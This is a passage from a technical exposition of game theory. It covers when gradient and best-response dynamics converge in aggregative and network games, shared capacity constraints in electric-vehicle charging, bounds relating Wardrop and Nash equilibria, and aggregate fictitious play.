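In the quarter-turn game, the sideways parts cancel when we sum the push over all players, leaving $\alpha = 1$. With three players and $\theta = 0.6$, $L^2$ is 2.44, so the limit is again 0.82. Gradient steps and partial best responses are the same here because each player's marginal payoff equals the gap between her best response and her current strategy.

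The market with budget and luxury versions from the previous section is strongly monotone for any number of firms. With six firms and a cross-effect $\kappa$ of 0.5, play does not converge if the firms take turns choosing their best responses. If all six simultaneously move 0.4 of the way to their best responses, total output's deviation from equilibrium shrinks to 0.64 of its size each period, and the differences between the firms shrink to 0.81 of theirs. Moving halfway to the best response also ends the cycle between the host and the parasite in the earlier network example.

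The general limit on the gradient step can be much smaller than necessary. In the linear Cournot market with constant marginal costs, $\alpha$ is 1 and $L$ is $N+1$, so the limit is $2/(N+1)^2$. But the process converges for any step below $2/(N+1)$. This is equivalent to the earlier limit of $4/(N+1)$ for partial best responses, because the two kinds of step are scaled differently.

### When players share a limit

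A power line may be able to serve only so many cars at once, so each car's feasible schedules depend on the other cars' schedules. Shared constraints like this usually create many equilibria. If two people each want one unit of a good and only one unit is available, every way of dividing it is an equilibrium, since neither can take more while the other keeps her share.

In *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017) select the equilibrium in which all players face the same price for using the shared capacity. Their gradient algorithm adjusts this price together with the strategies. A coordinator raises the price when planned use is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when planned use is below the limit. To anticipate the next move, the coordinator calculates planned use as twice the new value minus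 the old.

If $F$ is strongly monotone, the shared limits are linear and some further technical conditions hold, the algorithm converges for

$$\tau < \frac{2\alpha}{L^2 + \sqrt{L^4 + 4\alpha^2 A^2}},$$

where $A$ measures how strongly the strategies affect the shared limits. The permitted step is therefore never larger than $\alpha/L^2$, half of the limit without shared capacity. Paccagnan and colleagues test the algorithm on 100 cars over 24 hours with a cap on average charging. The cap binds in the middle of the night, when other demand is lowest.

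### Players who ignore their own influence

In the charging rounds, each car takes the broadcast average as given, like the aggregate-taking players discussed earlier. Engineers call an equilibrium of such players a Wardrop equilibrium, after J. Wardrop's 1952 paper on road traffic.

The advantage for engineers is that every player can respond to the same signal. To calculate a true best response, each player would need the average without her own contribution, which requires a separate message to every player.

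Paccagnan and colleagues show how close this comes to a Nash equilibrium when payoffs depend on the average strategy. Let $R$ be the largest possible size of a strategy, and let $L_2$ limit how much a player's payoff changes per unit change in the average. One player can shift the average by at most $2R/N$, so at a Wardrop equilibrium she can gain at most

$$\frac{2 R L_2}{N}$$

by deviating. This does not yet mean that the strategies are close to those in a Nash equilibrium. If the marginal payoffs of either kind of player are strongly monotone, the distance between the two lists of strategies is at most

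$$|x_{\text{Nash}} - x_{\text{Wardrop}}| \le \frac{L_2}{\alpha\sqrt{N}}.$$

The proof bounds the difference between the two versions of $F$. Each player's component differs by at most $L_2/N$, so the full vectors differ by at most $L_2/\sqrt{N}$ in Euclidean norm. Strong monotonicity then gives a bound on the distance between the equilibria.

For example, suppose the price is 12 minus average output, and each firm has a cost of $x_i^2/2$ and a capacity of 12. Every firm produces 6 in the Wardrop equilibrium. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5.71 with ten firms and 5.97 with a hundred. The distance between the two lists of outputs is 0.90 with ten firms and 0.30 with a hundred, while the theorem's bound is 3.8 and 1.2. Here the bound shrinks at the same rate as the actual distance but is about four times as large.

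The bound on the gain from deviating is much looser. With a hundred firms, the bound is 2.9, compared with a profit of 18, but a firm can gain only 0.002 by deviating.

Strong monotonicity can also weaken as players are added. If cars care only about their electricity bills, a car is indifferent between hours with the same price unless it takes into account that its own charging raises that price. This influence shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and so does $\alpha$ for the Nash version of the game. The bound on individual schedules then grows with $N$ and is useless. But if $\alpha$ now stands for the strong monotonicity of the price function itself, the distance between the two average schedules is still at most

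$$\sqrt{\frac{2 R L_2}{\alpha N}}.$$

The average schedule is what matters for the grid, although halving this bound requires four times as many cars. *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* (2018) considers the limit of infinitely many players, who may all differ, and studies how Nash equilibria of finite games approach the Wardrop equilibrium.

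### Which method a network allows

Full best responses and gradient steps require different conditions to converge, neither of which implies the other. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) compares them for games in which each player responds to a weighted sum of her neighbours' strategies. Strategies may have several dimensions, and links may run in one direction.

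Their tests have the form

$$h > k\,w(G).$$

Here $h$ is the smallest rate at which a player's marginal payoff falls as she does more, and $k$ is the strongest effect of her neighbours' weighted sum on her marginal payoff. The test takes $w(G)$ to be one of three summaries of the network: the spectral norm, which is the most that the network can stretch a list of strategies; the largest row sum, which is the largest total weight of any player's neighbours; or, if all links are mutual, the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue.

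| Summary used in the test | Full simultaneous best responses | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | converge | guaranteed |
| Largest row sum | converge | not guaranteed |
| Lowest eigenvalue, with the same non-negative influence matrix for all players | can fail | guaranteed |
| Lowest eigenvalue, with scalar substitutes of different strengths | can fail | not guaranteed |

In the last two cases the equilibrium is still unique, and continuous-time best-response dynamics converge under Parise and Ozdaglar's assumptions. A non-negative influence matrix corresponds roughly to strategic substitutes.

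The three-player quarter-turn game with $\theta = 0.6$ passes only the test based on the lowest eigenvalue. In this game, $h = 1$ and $k = 0.6$. The network of three linked players has a spectral norm and a largest row sum of 2, so the first two tests fail, since $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ is greater than 1. The network's lowest eigenvalue is $-1$, so the third test compares 0.6 with 1 and passes. These results agree with the game's dynamics, in which full best responses diverge and small steps converge.

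When influence runs one way, the row test can guarantee that full best responses converge in a large population where the spectral-norm test fails. Suppose the only links run from one trend-setter to each of the other $N-1$ players, and each link has weight 1. The largest row sum is then 1 however many followers there are, but the spectral norm is $\sqrt{N-1}$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases.

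All three tests are stricter when activities are interdependent. Parise and Ozdaglar use the example of young people who divide their effort between crime and education, where more of one makes the other less attractive. If this interdependence has strength $\beta$ and neighbours' effort in each activity affects only that activity, $h$ falls from 1 to $1 - |\beta|$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the tests allow neighbours only half as much influence as without the interdependence.

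### Prescribed steps and learned responses

Most of these rules are algorithms to be installed, and their convergence is weak evidence of how people would behave. In the charging game, a coordinator collects the replies and decides how far the signal moves. Choosing a safe fixed step requires knowing how strongly all the players affect one another. The cars also plan before they charge, so they never pay the prices of the intermediate rounds and lose nothing by adjusting slowly.

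Firms in a market earn profits in every period, so a partial step gives up some of what a full best response would earn. With quadratic payoffs the loss is moderate, because moving half of the way earns three quarters of the gain. The subjects in Huck and colleagues' four-firm experiment moved 0.43 of the way on average without being told to. Steps of that size would stabilise the quarter-turn game with three players, but not with ten, where steps have to be below 0.07. The game has no mechanism that makes players take smaller steps when there are more of them.

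Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, study a rule that needs no coordinator. Players choose from a finite list of actions and care only about how many others choose each one, so the aggregate is a vector of counts. Each player records how often she has seen each combination of counts and plays a best response to those frequencies. This is a version of fictitious play, in which players usually keep a separate record for every opponent.

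The convergence result requires each player's payoff to be the sum of separate payoffs from playing against each opponent. Each action then has the same expected payoff under both kinds of record, so the new rule converges whenever ordinary fictitious play does, for example in potential games and in zero-sum games of this kind.

The records of counts are more useful when players have to learn their own payoffs. With five players and three actions, each player has to learn 45 payoffs instead of 243. Kara and Başar prove that play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium under the same conditions, and they use simulations to support the claim that it does so faster. The rule has little support so far as a description of how people play, since ordinary fictitious play predicted individual choices poorly in Huck and colleagues' experiment.
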